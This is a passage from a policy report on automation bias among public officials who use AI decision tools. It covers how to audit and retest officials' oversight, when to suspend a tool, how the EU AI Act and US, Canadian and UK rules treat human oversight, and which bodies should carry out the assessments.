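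Automation bias causes harm when officials agree with a tool that is wrong, but most agencies checking how officials use a tool will be tempted to look at the overrides, because there are few of them and the software lists them. Suppose officials make 10,000 decisions and override the tool in 200 of them. The agency draws 300 of the 9,800 agreements at random and asks other officials to decide them afresh, without seeing the tool's advice or the first decision. A senior panel settles any differences and finds 12 wrong decisions, or 4% of the sample. This suggests that about 390 of all the agreements are wrong, with a margin of error from roughly 200 to 600. Even if all 200 overrides were mistaken, there would probably be more errors among the agreements.

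Override logs are still useful if the agency knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the two rates, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. The comparison sets an upper limit:

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ tool's error rate

If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and officials override 3%, they catch at most 30% of its errors, even if every override is correct. But a high override rate doesn't show that officials catch most errors. The official in the example overrode 8.6% of outputs, enough to catch 86% of the errors, but she caught 32%.

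Green also proposes that agencies compare overrides across racial groups. An agency could use a log to find a pattern like the one in Kentucky, where judges rejected lenient ratings more often for Black defendants, but it would have to examine the cases to learn which decisions were right.

### Retesting

An approval should cover one version of the tool, one use and one set of working conditions. A new language model behind the same interface can make different mistakes, and officials who have learned to spot the old ones may miss them. The agency should run the new version on a fixed set of cases, look for new kinds of error, and give a sample of officials a short test built around them. A new use requires the full test. For example, if staff used a score to prioritise visits and it becomes a reason to remove children, the old result is very weak evidence about the new decision.

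The tool can also get worse without being altered, because the people and problems it deals with change. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring it on new cases from current work, which can reveal a failure before anyone reports one. The agency could schedule this as a regular inspection, like a car's warrant of fitness. They also recommend testing the officials without the tool. In their illustration, a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that do not gives a standard error of about 0.25 for one reviewer's sensitivity, which is too large to reveal a small decline. The agency would therefore need to pool results from many staff or wait longer between tests.

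Each retest should compare the results with those of the original unaided officials as well as those of the previous version. If the agency accepts a loss of up to 2 points at each update, five updates could add up to a loss of 10 points without any of them failing.

### When to suspend a tool

Before launch, when it is easiest to be strict, the agency should write down its grounds for suspending the tool. A change that removes the basis for the tool's approval justifies stopping at once, while other changes justify it only when there is enough evidence to rule out chance.

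| What the agency finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier has changed the model without notice | Suspend until the new version passes a retest |
| A data fault is producing wrong outputs, as in Allegheny County | Suspend at once and identify the affected cases |
| Staff have started using the tool for a decision that the test did not cover | Stop that use |
| Officials catch fewer planted errors than the pass mark requires | Suspend if the fall is too large to be chance |
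| Weighted errors, or errors for one group, exceed the unaided level | Suspend the recommendations responsible, or the whole tool |
| Caseloads rise above the level in the test | Reduce them by a fixed date or suspend |

An agency can allow for chance by setting the threshold for planted errors below the share that officials usually catch. Suppose officials usually catch 70%, and the agency suspends the tool if they catch fewer than 60% of the 120 errors planted in a month. If their underlying rate has not changed and the results are independent, a false alarm will occur in less than 1% of months. If the underlying rate has fallen to 50%, the agency will detect the decline in the first month about 98% of the time. A threshold of 69% would detect smaller declines, but it would also suspend the tool every few months when the underlying rate had not changed.

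Suspension protects people only if the agency can still make decisions without the tool. Gan and Gan discuss other ways to get through such a period, such as delaying decisions that can wait or asking officials to treat more cases as suspect. In their illustration, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets the least prepared organisation catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. A benefits office could, for example, continue payments in doubtful cases until somebody has time to review them properly.

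If officials passed the test in March and failed it in September, the agency can't tell when their checking got worse, so it should also reopen a sample of the decisions made since March. It should start with those in which an official agreed with the tool and someone lost a benefit, a home or a child.

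## What current rules require and what a paper review can show

In 2022, Green found no policy that required an agency to evaluate officials and tools together before deployment. That still appears to be true of the main rules in the European Union, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. None of them expressly requires an agency to show that its officials can catch a tool's errors, although a strict regulator could interpret wording in the EU's AI Act and US federal guidance as requiring this.

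| Rule | What it requires of the person | What it requires before use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Competence, training, authority and the means to stay aware of automation bias | Tests of the system by its provider, and a rights assessment by public bodies |
| US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact uses | Training and "assessment" | Tests and an impact assessment |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels | A scored questionnaire and checks for biased data |
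| UK data protection law | "Meaningful" involvement, or extra safeguards apply | An impact assessment where the risk to people is high |

An agency could fully comply with most of these rules and still not know whether its officials catch 10% or 90% of the tool's errors.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in education, public services, asylum and criminal justice. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits office buys a fraud-detection tool, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer.

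The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively". They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, known in the article as automation bias. This last requirement is weaker than the others, because an official can know that she tends to defer to the software and still do so.

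Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so police officers like those in the London trial may not have to follow it. Separate confirmation matters because, as the EDPS notes, the first judgement can't bias the second if two officials decide without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS distinguishes this from having a second official review the first one's decision.

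The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. These duties are useful, and an agency that kept good logs could run many of the audits needed for automation bias. But the article does not mention automation bias, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so each agency decides how many cases an official has to check.

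Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a test of officials. Providers must test high-risk systems before use, partly to ensure that the systems meet the Act's other requirements for them, including human oversight under Article 14. A provider probably cannot test whether people can oversee a system effectively without asking some people to oversee it. But Article 9 does not mention officials or planted errors, and a provider might argue that checking that the override button works is enough. Even a conscientious provider could not reproduce the caseload of every agency that buys its product.

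Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* quotes the requirement for "an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights". According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, the assessment must describe the people affected, the risks to them and the human oversight measures, and the deployer must notify the authorities of the results. An agency can describe its oversight measures accurately without knowing whether they work. It could attach the results of an experiment, and probably should for a serious decision, but the duty to describe the measures does not require it to test them.

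None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which covers most of the government uses discussed here, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, the amendment also allows more flexibility in rights assessments and softens the requirements on AI literacy.

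Public authorities may have even longer to make the high-risk tools they already use comply with the Act. According to SAIG, a site that tracks the Act's deadlines, they have until 2 August 2030, unless someone substantially modifies the tool first. An agency that introduces such a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the Act's oversight requirements apply.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards, as the Council of the EU acknowledges in the amendment. The standards are meant to set out in detail how providers can comply, so they could still require a test of human oversight.

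### Why awareness is a weak requirement

Article 14 seems to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only automation bias. The European Parliament had referred to experiments showing that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, leave this out.

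Their first criticism is that the Act requires awareness of automation bias when it should require a reduction in it. A provider could treat the duty as a notification requirement and put a warning in the manual. Article 14 does not call for measures that can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as a lighter caseload. The experiments support this criticism, since doctors who had spent 20 hours learning about AI still followed a chatbot's planted errors.

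Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and whether officials have to account for their decisions. All of these can contribute to automation bias, which occurs in the deployer's office. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the Act's origins in product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product.

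Placing a duty on the provider makes some sense, because the provider can fix a confusing screen once for every customer. But the provider of a child welfare tool cannot control whether social workers get 35 minutes for each case or five. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law can plausibly be read as making deployers responsible too, because officials can hardly have the "necessary" training and support if nobody has dealt with a risk that the Act names. Stating the deployer's responsibility clearly in Article 26 would be better than relying on a court to agree with that reading.

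The focus on a single bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider worried about fines might design its screens to make officials doubt everything, and needless overrides would harm the agency and the people it serves. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors that give machines more power. That preference is defensible when a tool recommends detention, but harder to defend when a suspicious official refuses a benefit that the tool correctly recommended paying.

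Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that issuing a warning does not by itself fulfil a provider's duty. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think someone has to assess whether the warning worked. On that reading, the Act already comes close to requiring a test. They doubt that a court could easily establish automation bias after a disputed decision, because one bad decision does not prove a bias and re-enacting an agency's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information officials received and the time they spent on each decision.

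This is a good argument for collecting the evidence earlier. An agency that tests its officials before deployment does not have to reconstruct their working conditions years later for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They propose instead that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would keep the rules up to date, but an agency would still not know whether its own staff resemble the people in the research.

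Even a well-drafted duty would not cover some tools. Under Article 6, a provider can decide that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias makes this exemption risky because officials may in practice defer to a system that was meant only to support them. If the provider claims the exemption, Article 14 no longer applies, and no authority has to approve the claim beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before using the exemption.

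EU data protection law may fill part of this gap. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green objected that even a nominal human role was enough to avoid such rules, but the EU's Court of Justice has since made that harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the court considered whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the score, even though a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could comply with the AI Act, make its officials aware of automation bias and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. A test that showed officials the same files with opposite scores would give good evidence of how decisive the score was.

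### American rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer. The agency could still argue that its official's judgement, rather than the tool's output, is the principal basis for each decision. Whether that is true depends on how much the official defers to the tool, which a test for automation bias would measure.

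The memorandum requires tests before deployment that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". Officials will affect those outcomes, so an agency could reasonably conclude that officials have to take part in the tests. But for agencies without access to a vendor's model, the memorandum suggests querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Both methods test the tool alone. Agencies must also assess the tool's expected benefit against their existing process, using metrics or qualitative analysis. An experiment with a group of unaided officials would satisfy this requirement well, but a short written argument might also be enough.

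The memorandum's minimum practices also include "sufficient training and assessment" of the people who operate the AI or use its output, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This is the most promising phrase in any of these rules, because "assessment" could mean planting errors and counting how many of them officials catch. But an agency could also choose to meet the requirement with a ten-question quiz at the end of an online course.

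Agencies had a year to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, provided the agency follows the practices where it can and lets people opt out where possible. This exemption makes field trials easier to run, but it also means that officials' use of a tool could first be tested on members of the public.

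A 2025 Virginia law requires a human decision-maker in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, but courts already had one when Green criticised their use of risk scores. A 2023 Connecticut law bars state agencies from introducing an AI system until they have assessed it for unlawful discrimination. Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law comes closer to requiring a proper test, because an agency that uses the technology for significant decisions must first test it "in operational conditions". An agency could include the officers who act on the matches in that test, but the law requires it to test only the service.

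### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's directive, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that help officials decide as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lowest levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two highest.

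Written answers to the questionnaire can be enough to move a system to a lower level. Some questions measure risk and others measure what the department has done to reduce it. If the department gets at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system scoring 58% would be at Level III (51% to 75%), but the deduction would lower its score to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. The department would no longer need a person to make the final decision, although nobody had observed the system or its users at work.

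That may be a good result, since a reviewer adds little if the safeguards are real and the tool is accurate. The directive also makes departments check for biased data before launch and asks for more training as the impact level rises. At the highest level, the department needs a way to verify that staff have completed the training. Completion is much easier to verify than whether the training helped anyone notice a wrong recommendation.

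In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

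Molly's borough would probably say that she is meaningfully involved in decisions about calls, because she takes the call and can reject the rating. The borough would struggle to defend that claim if a test showed that she and her colleagues nearly always followed the rating, even when the call plainly contradicted it. The Act does not require such a test, though it gives the borough a reason to want this evidence, or perhaps to avoid creating it.

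*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* mentions Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, which already require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions but in less specific terms than the EU.

### What an inspector can find

Because the rules do not require experiments, most agencies will probably assess human oversight on paper. An inspector might go through a questionnaire, read the manuals, look at the screen officials use and ask how many cases each official handles. Such a review is cheap and can reveal serious faults before anyone recruits officials for a test.

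The EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. These conditions are a reasonable framework for such a review, though the EDPS does not present them as an interpretation of the law.

| Condition | What an inspector can look at | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system lets the official intervene | The override button, and the number of steps it takes | She never uses it |
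| She can get the information she needs | Whether the original file is open beside the output | She does not read it, or misses the point |
| She has the authority to disagree | Rules on signatures, written reasons and appeals | Her manager discourages overrides in conversation |
| Her intentions fit the role | Targets, job descriptions and incentives | She shares the tool's prejudices |

A British immigration tool shows how much an inspector can learn from a manual. The Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases for action. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the newspaper, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but did not have to give a reason for accepting one. The Home Office has said that officials review every recommendation.

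An inspector could find that imbalance in an afternoon. The imbalance makes agreeing with the tool easier for an official with a long queue, much as Allegheny County's paperwork does for call screeners. Explanations of overrides help the developer find faults in the tool, so asking for a reason for either choice would be better than asking for none. But the manuals cannot show how many wrong recommendations officials accepted, or how many they would have rejected if both choices had taken the same effort.

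Management's targets can be just as revealing. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and generated debt notices from the differences. The EDPS reports that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but that many processed them without a proper review because the targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Anyone who read the targets alongside the reviewer's job description would have had good reason to doubt that the notices would be properly reviewed.

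Inspectors can also calculate whether officials will have enough time to review the files. Suppose a tool will send 1,200 flagged claims a week to ten officials, who each have 30 hours to review them. They will have an average of 15 minutes per claim. If experienced staff need 25 minutes just to read a typical file, the agency can expect officials to skip much of the reading, even without running an experiment. Where the tool is already in use elsewhere, time stamps can provide similar evidence. If nobody can read a file in under ten minutes and the median decision takes four minutes, officials made at least half of their decisions without reading the whole file.

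A paper review should also cover training materials. The EDPS recommends that courses include cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also describes a tool used in the Basque Country to assess the risk of partner violence, where judges and police reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores. An inspector can check whether a course includes real failures and whether staff can explain what a score means, but neither check shows whether staff will reject a wrong score when they are busy.

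Once the tool is running, an audit of its logs adds some evidence about officials' behaviour. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that low override rates like this one are ambiguous. It advises agencies to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when officials rely heavily on its recommendations. This is sensible because the tool then has to be good enough to work without the reviewer's help.

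### Six principles for dividing the work

John Zerilli and his co-authors are more interested in whether officials should be checking the tool at all. To go with their advice to split decisions into parts, they offer six principles for judging a design:

- **Division of labour:** the official and the tool have clearly separate responsibilities.
- **Complementarity:** each handles the parts it does better.
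- **Dynamism:** they can hand work back and forth where both are competent and this improves the result.
- **Co-evolution:** users can adapt the tool as their needs change.
- **Pragmatism:** the tool fits existing ways of working, even if these look old-fashioned.
- **Context-sensitivity:** the agency weighs the other principles according to the decision.

They apply these to New Zealand's accident compensation system, which puts claims through three automated checks. The first looks for missing information, such as the date of the accident. The second tries to match the description to a known type of accident, such as a fall. Claims that fail either of these checks go to staff. The third uses a statistical model built on 12 million past claims to estimate the probability that the claim should succeed, and accepts it if the estimate is high enough. If the estimate is too low, a second model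 rates the claim's complexity, and the system accepts simple claims and sends complex ones to staff.

Zerilli and his co-authors think the design does well on division of labour, complementarity and context-sensitivity. It has no handing back and forth between staff and the tool, but they see little need for it here. An inspector could reach much the same view from a flowchart. The inspector could also see the most important feature on paper, which is that only staff can decline a claim, so nobody has to catch a wrongful refusal by the tool.

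The flowchart cannot show whether the automated part meets the near-perfect standard. An agency needs accuracy data for that. If it infers accuracy from a neat design instead, it replaces an untested assumption about the official with one about the software.

Some of the principles also conflict with the rules an agency must follow, or with testing itself. Complementarity would effectively bar officials from interfering with the tool's part of the decision, but Article 14 of the AI Act requires that they be able to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output. Co-evolution encourages staff to keep adapting a tool, but a test result applies to the version used in the test. An agency that values both will have to decide which changes require a new test.

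Zerilli and his co-authors admit that their framework does not show what over-reliance looks like. They observe that most design research in this field tries to prevent over-reliance rather than detect it, partly because its signs differ from one system to the next. The principles are therefore most useful when an agency is designing a tool or deciding what to repair, and are a poor basis for certifying that human oversight works.

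### When the paperwork is in order

A bad result from a paper review is usually more informative than a good one. Officials who cannot open the original file will have trouble catching a summary's omissions, whatever their training, but confirming that they can open it does not show that they will.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that officials oversee the tool well in half of all agencies. A checklist passes 90% of those agencies, but it also passes 70% of the agencies where officials oversee the tool badly, because most agencies can produce a training record and an override button. Among the agencies that pass, the share with good oversight is:

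0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 56%

Among those that fail, it is:

0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 25%

A pass barely raises the estimate above the 50% that anyone would have guessed without the checklist, while a fail cuts it to 25%. A more demanding checklist would predict better, but nobody knows the real figures, because finding them would require testing officials in many agencies and comparing the results with the agencies' paperwork. Until someone does that, a longer checklist may look more rigorous without predicting any better.

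*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of items that such a checklist might take from Article 14, including that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much and that there is a stop button. Its authors, two of them academics and one from Germany's federal office for information security, worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an agency could always justify its choices afterwards as the best available.

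They also acknowledge that experiments take staff, money and expertise in studying people, and that a result from one setting may not apply in another. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and run an experiment if the checklist does not give a clear enough answer. This would save money, but an agency with immaculate paperwork would never have to test its officials, even though its oversight could still be very poor.

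It would be better to require an experiment only when the decision is serious enough, and to use the paper review to prepare for it. Molly's borough could first remove any unequal paperwork, give social workers access to the full record and set a realistic caseload. If it tested the social workers before making those changes, it would spend about 240 working days confirming problems that an inspector could have found in the paper review. After the changes, the experiment would measure how often Molly and her colleagues still follow a wrong rating, which can't be learned from the documents.

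## Who should carry out the assessment

Before a borough buys an AI tool for social work, someone has to run the experiment, judge the result and stop the purchase if officials do badly. The borough knows social work, but it has already decided that it wants a tool. The vendor knows the software, but it loses money if the test goes badly. A university could design a good trial, but it could not stop the purchase.

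| Candidate | Knowledge of the workplace | Technical skill | Independence | Access | Cost | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Low | High on the software | None | Full to the tool, little to officials or files | Hidden in the price | None over the buyer |
| Deploying agency | Highest | Often low | Low | Full to officials and files | Staff time | Yes, with little wish to use it |
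| Central government unit | Moderate | Can build one shared team | Partial | Good, if ministers insist | Shared between agencies | Only if ministers grant it |
| Existing regulator | Good within its field | Often low on AI | Fairly high | Depends on its legal powers | Extra work for existing staff | Within its remit |
| New specialist regulator | Low at first | High, if it can recruit | High, if its funding is secure | Needs a new law | High to set up | Yes, if the law provides it |
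| Auditors or universities | Varies | High | Depends on who pays | By agreement | High for each test | None |

These ratings are rough, and a particular agency or regulator could be much better or worse than its row suggests.

### Vendors and agencies that test themselves

A vendor can study its tool once for all its customers, and it knows more than anyone else about how the tool fails. But it can also bias a test without lying, by choosing easy cases or planting errors too absurd to miss. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper for the New Zealand think tank Maxim Institute, similarly warns that AI companies have an interest in training courses that steer agencies towards their own products. It says agencies should buy training from someone independent.

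An agency has a subtler conflict of interest, because by the time it assesses a tool, its managers have usually spent money on the project and promised results. The best-documented example of self-assessment in the New Zealand literature is the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework, an interactive questionnaire that the Ministry of Social Development developed with Tim Dare of the University of Auckland. Teams building a tool answer questions about who would benefit and who might suffer, whether the ministry needs the personal information, whether that information is accurate and secure, and whether the tool would discriminate.

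Gavaghan and colleagues thought other departments should use a self-assessment questionnaire like the ministry's. Teams answer the questions early enough to remove problems from the design, and their answers leave a record of what they decided. The questionnaire also makes data scientists and policy analysts discuss things they are likely to misunderstand. But such standards are less visible to the public than laws, nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed the results, and some harms appear only once a tool is in use. They therefore wanted self-assessment to work alongside independent oversight.

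A more specific gap for automation bias is that the topics Gavaghan and colleagues list do not include whether staff can recognise a wrong output. The ministry could easily add that question, but a project team would have to guess the answer unless somebody had tested the staff.

Internal checks also last only as long as senior managers want them. Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment stopped work on an AI policy in March 2026, the same month it received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes". Staff had raised concerns about governance and risk assessments when the ministry consulted them, but it did not tell them it had dropped the policy.

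### The regulator proposed in 2019

Gavaghan and colleagues recommended that New Zealand consider an independent regulator for the predictive algorithms its government uses. They did not think individual rights were enough. People often don't know that an algorithm has affected them, and someone challenging a single decision cannot see whether the tool treats a whole group unfairly. Courts can't act until somebody sues, and a small country has few test cases. A regulator can employ specialists and investigate before anyone is harmed, though it is less accountable to the public than a parliament.

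One possible model is the approval of medicines. Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency for algorithms, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Its mildest powers would be to set standards and sort algorithms into types. It could also make companies disclose technical details. Its strongest power would be to require approval before deployment, which Tutt would reserve for the most "opaque, complex, and dangerous" algorithms. Approval would cover particular uses, and a company that marketed its algorithm for any other use could face legal penalties.

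Gavaghan and colleagues liked the idea of approving uses. Their example is a New Zealand screening tool for young offenders, which could have raised new ethical problems if the government had used it to assign offenders to boot camps. New Zealand checks medicines both before and after they go on sale. The health minister must consent to a medicine after its safety, quality and efficacy have been assessed. Manufacturers must then report serious harms, and the authorities can withdraw a medicine that proves unsafe or ineffective.

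Requiring proof of efficacy would be a great improvement on requiring a description of safeguards. But a regulator that approved a risk score once for the whole country would miss local differences in how well officials oversee it. A pill works in much the same way in every hospital, whereas a score that careful officials oversee well in one county may mislead overworked officials in the next.

The second model was the hazardous substances law, which exempts the least dangerous substances and sets requirements for the rest according to how dangerous they are. Gavaghan and colleagues admit that a biased algorithm may not look as dangerous as an explosive, but they argue that the harm can still be very large when a decision concerns a prisoner's release or a child's removal from home.

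A threshold would keep the number of tests manageable, but Tutt's criteria would put it in the wrong place for automation bias. The Polish profiling system was a simple points score, neither complex nor very opaque once outsiders had seen the questions, yet staff almost never overrode it. A better threshold would depend on how serious the decision is and how much the official relies on the tool. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, offers a way to set it by sorting tasks according to how routine they are and whether a mistake could interfere with someone's human rights. Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks routine tasks with serious consequences may be the most difficult, because the tool does them so reliably that reviewers stop expecting errors. Tools for those tasks should be among the first a regulator tests.

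The third model was a "trusted third party", an idea from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. A vendor would open its system to a body that could examine it without revealing trade secrets. Gavaghan and colleagues thought New Zealand would not need this if agencies continued to avoid algorithms whose owners wanted to keep them secret. That was reasonable in 2019, when agencies tended to build their own tools, but it is much less reasonable now that they can buy access to language models from large foreign companies.

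They drew on these models for the idea of a "safety check" before an agency uses a new tool or gives an old one a new purpose. Technical experts would confirm that the tool was accurate and transparent, and members with legal and ethical expertise would look for breaches of privacy or human rights. The tool would also get a regular "warrant of fitness", like a car's, to check for harms that appeared later.

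Gavaghan and colleagues outlined a process in which an agency would first assess its proposal under its own framework and send the regulator a report, including a rating of the tool's accuracy. The regulator could accept the report, ask for more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. Agencies would then report back every one or three years, and the regulator would keep a public register. They preferred a "hard-edged" body with the power to refuse, but warned that such powers mean little without the capacity to enforce them.

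### What the safety check would have missed

Gavaghan and colleagues call automation complacency and bias "pernicious and potentially intractable", and doubt that expertise or training prevents them. An assessor who agrees cannot accept professional qualifications or training as evidence that officials will catch a tool's errors. Yet neither the safety check nor the agency's report to the regulator would measure how officials behave with the tool. Gavaghan and colleagues discuss human control later, as part of continuing monitoring, and warn that a one-off assessment cannot show whether an agency is handling it adequately.

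The omission partly follows from their rule that tools in high-stakes decisions should be much better than people, which would leave few errors for a vigilant official to catch. But they allow exceptions, and say researchers still need to find out whether warnings, or asking officials for their own view first, reduce automation bias. A regulator could have answered that question for each tool as part of the safety check.

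The regulator that Gavaghan and colleagues propose would need different staff to assess tools for automation bias. They model its membership on New Zealand's advisory committee on assisted reproduction, which by law must include experts in ethics, law and Māori customary values, and people who can speak for consumers and children. For algorithms, they suggest experts in computer science, data analytics, law and ethics, along with people whom the decisions are likely to harm. The list includes no specialist in experiments on human behaviour, and without one, the regulator would struggle to tell a good test of officials from a bad one.

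David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, came closer to proposing such a test in his reaction to the recommendation in the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a regulator that, like a medicines agency, would require independent studies showing that an algorithm was effective and proof that officials were using it correctly. The regulator could also stop an algorithm's use. Parry argued that only open, well-designed trials could establish the value of these systems, not inspection against a set of rules.

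### The case for existing regulators

In 2018, however, a House of Lords committee concluded that existing sector regulators were best placed to judge how any new AI rules would affect their sectors. Coravos and colleagues, whom Gavaghan and colleagues cite, also doubted that a single AI regulator could work across every field, and thought healthcare was already well placed to regulate its own algorithms.

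This argument is particularly strong for a test of officials. To plant an error in a child protection file, testers have to know which details would worry a good social worker, and to set the pass mark they have to know how missed cases and needless visits affect a family. A general AI regulator would also have to learn the equivalent for bail, benefits and immigration.

Gavaghan and colleagues had three objections to relying on existing bodies:

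- **Diffuseness:** an agency would have to deal separately with the Privacy Commissioner, the Human Rights Commission and perhaps the national statistics office.
- **Capacity:** the work could be a substantial extra burden for each of them.
- **Expertise:** it was not clear that any of them could check an algorithm's accuracy or look for bias.

The objection about diffuseness still holds. According to the New Zealand Government's *AI Guidance issued to clipboard wielders; how to raise productivity* (2026), the country has more than 260 regulators, 95 of them in central government, though any one tool would concern only a few. The other two objections are weaker, because a new regulator would also start without staff. But it would need to recruit only one team of experimenters, while existing regulators might need several. Gavaghan and colleagues accept that an existing body could take on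 the whole job if the government gave it more resources, much as the online safety charity Netsafe took on complaints about harmful digital communications.

The legal scholar Chris Reed objected that it was too early for any AI regulator because nobody yet knew which risks it should reduce. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that the risks of predictive algorithms in government were already fairly clear. There is much more evidence on automation bias now.

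A central government unit could also set up one assessment team for all departments, but governments often ask such units to promote AI. Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2018, had a mission to drive adoption when Gavaghan and colleagues described it. Staff whose success depends on how many tools departments adopt would find it awkward to reject one.

Regulators can also have a conflict of interest if they use AI themselves. The New Zealand guidance encourages regulators to use AI to detect breaches of the rules and decide whom to inspect first. A regulator that does this should have someone else test its inspectors for automation bias.

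### Auditors and universities

The Dane County trial shows that university researchers can run a careful experiment inside a working court, but also that their results can come too late to affect the decision. Academics have little reason to repeat a test each time a supplier updates its software, because few journals would publish the result.

Commercial auditors would probably be quicker than academics, but an agency that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one, which puts pressure on auditors to be lenient. A government could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to agencies and paying them from a central fund. Neither auditors nor academics can forbid a purchase, so their findings matter only if someone with that power has to act on them.

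Canada's federal directive specifies which levels of impact require peer review and which experts may do it, and it requires more expertise as the impact rises (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, 2026). The government could likewise require someone trained in experiments to approve the design of a test.

### Public approval

Green puts less emphasis on who runs the experiments. In his plan, developers and governments run them themselves, and the outside check comes afterwards, when the agency must publish its evidence and win approval from the public or an elected body.

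For cities, he suggests following the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants surveillance technology must first send the City Council a report on how it would use and govern the technology and what effects it would have. The report is public, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting to approve or reject the proposal. Under a similar process, councillors could refuse a proposal, and voters could hold them responsible for bad decisions.

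For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure. An agency making or changing a regulation must announce its proposal, accept and consider comments, and explain how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether it did. The procedure gives the public less power than the Cambridge system, because the agency still makes the final decision. But it creates a written record, and an agency that ignored evidence of automation bias would have to defend that in court.

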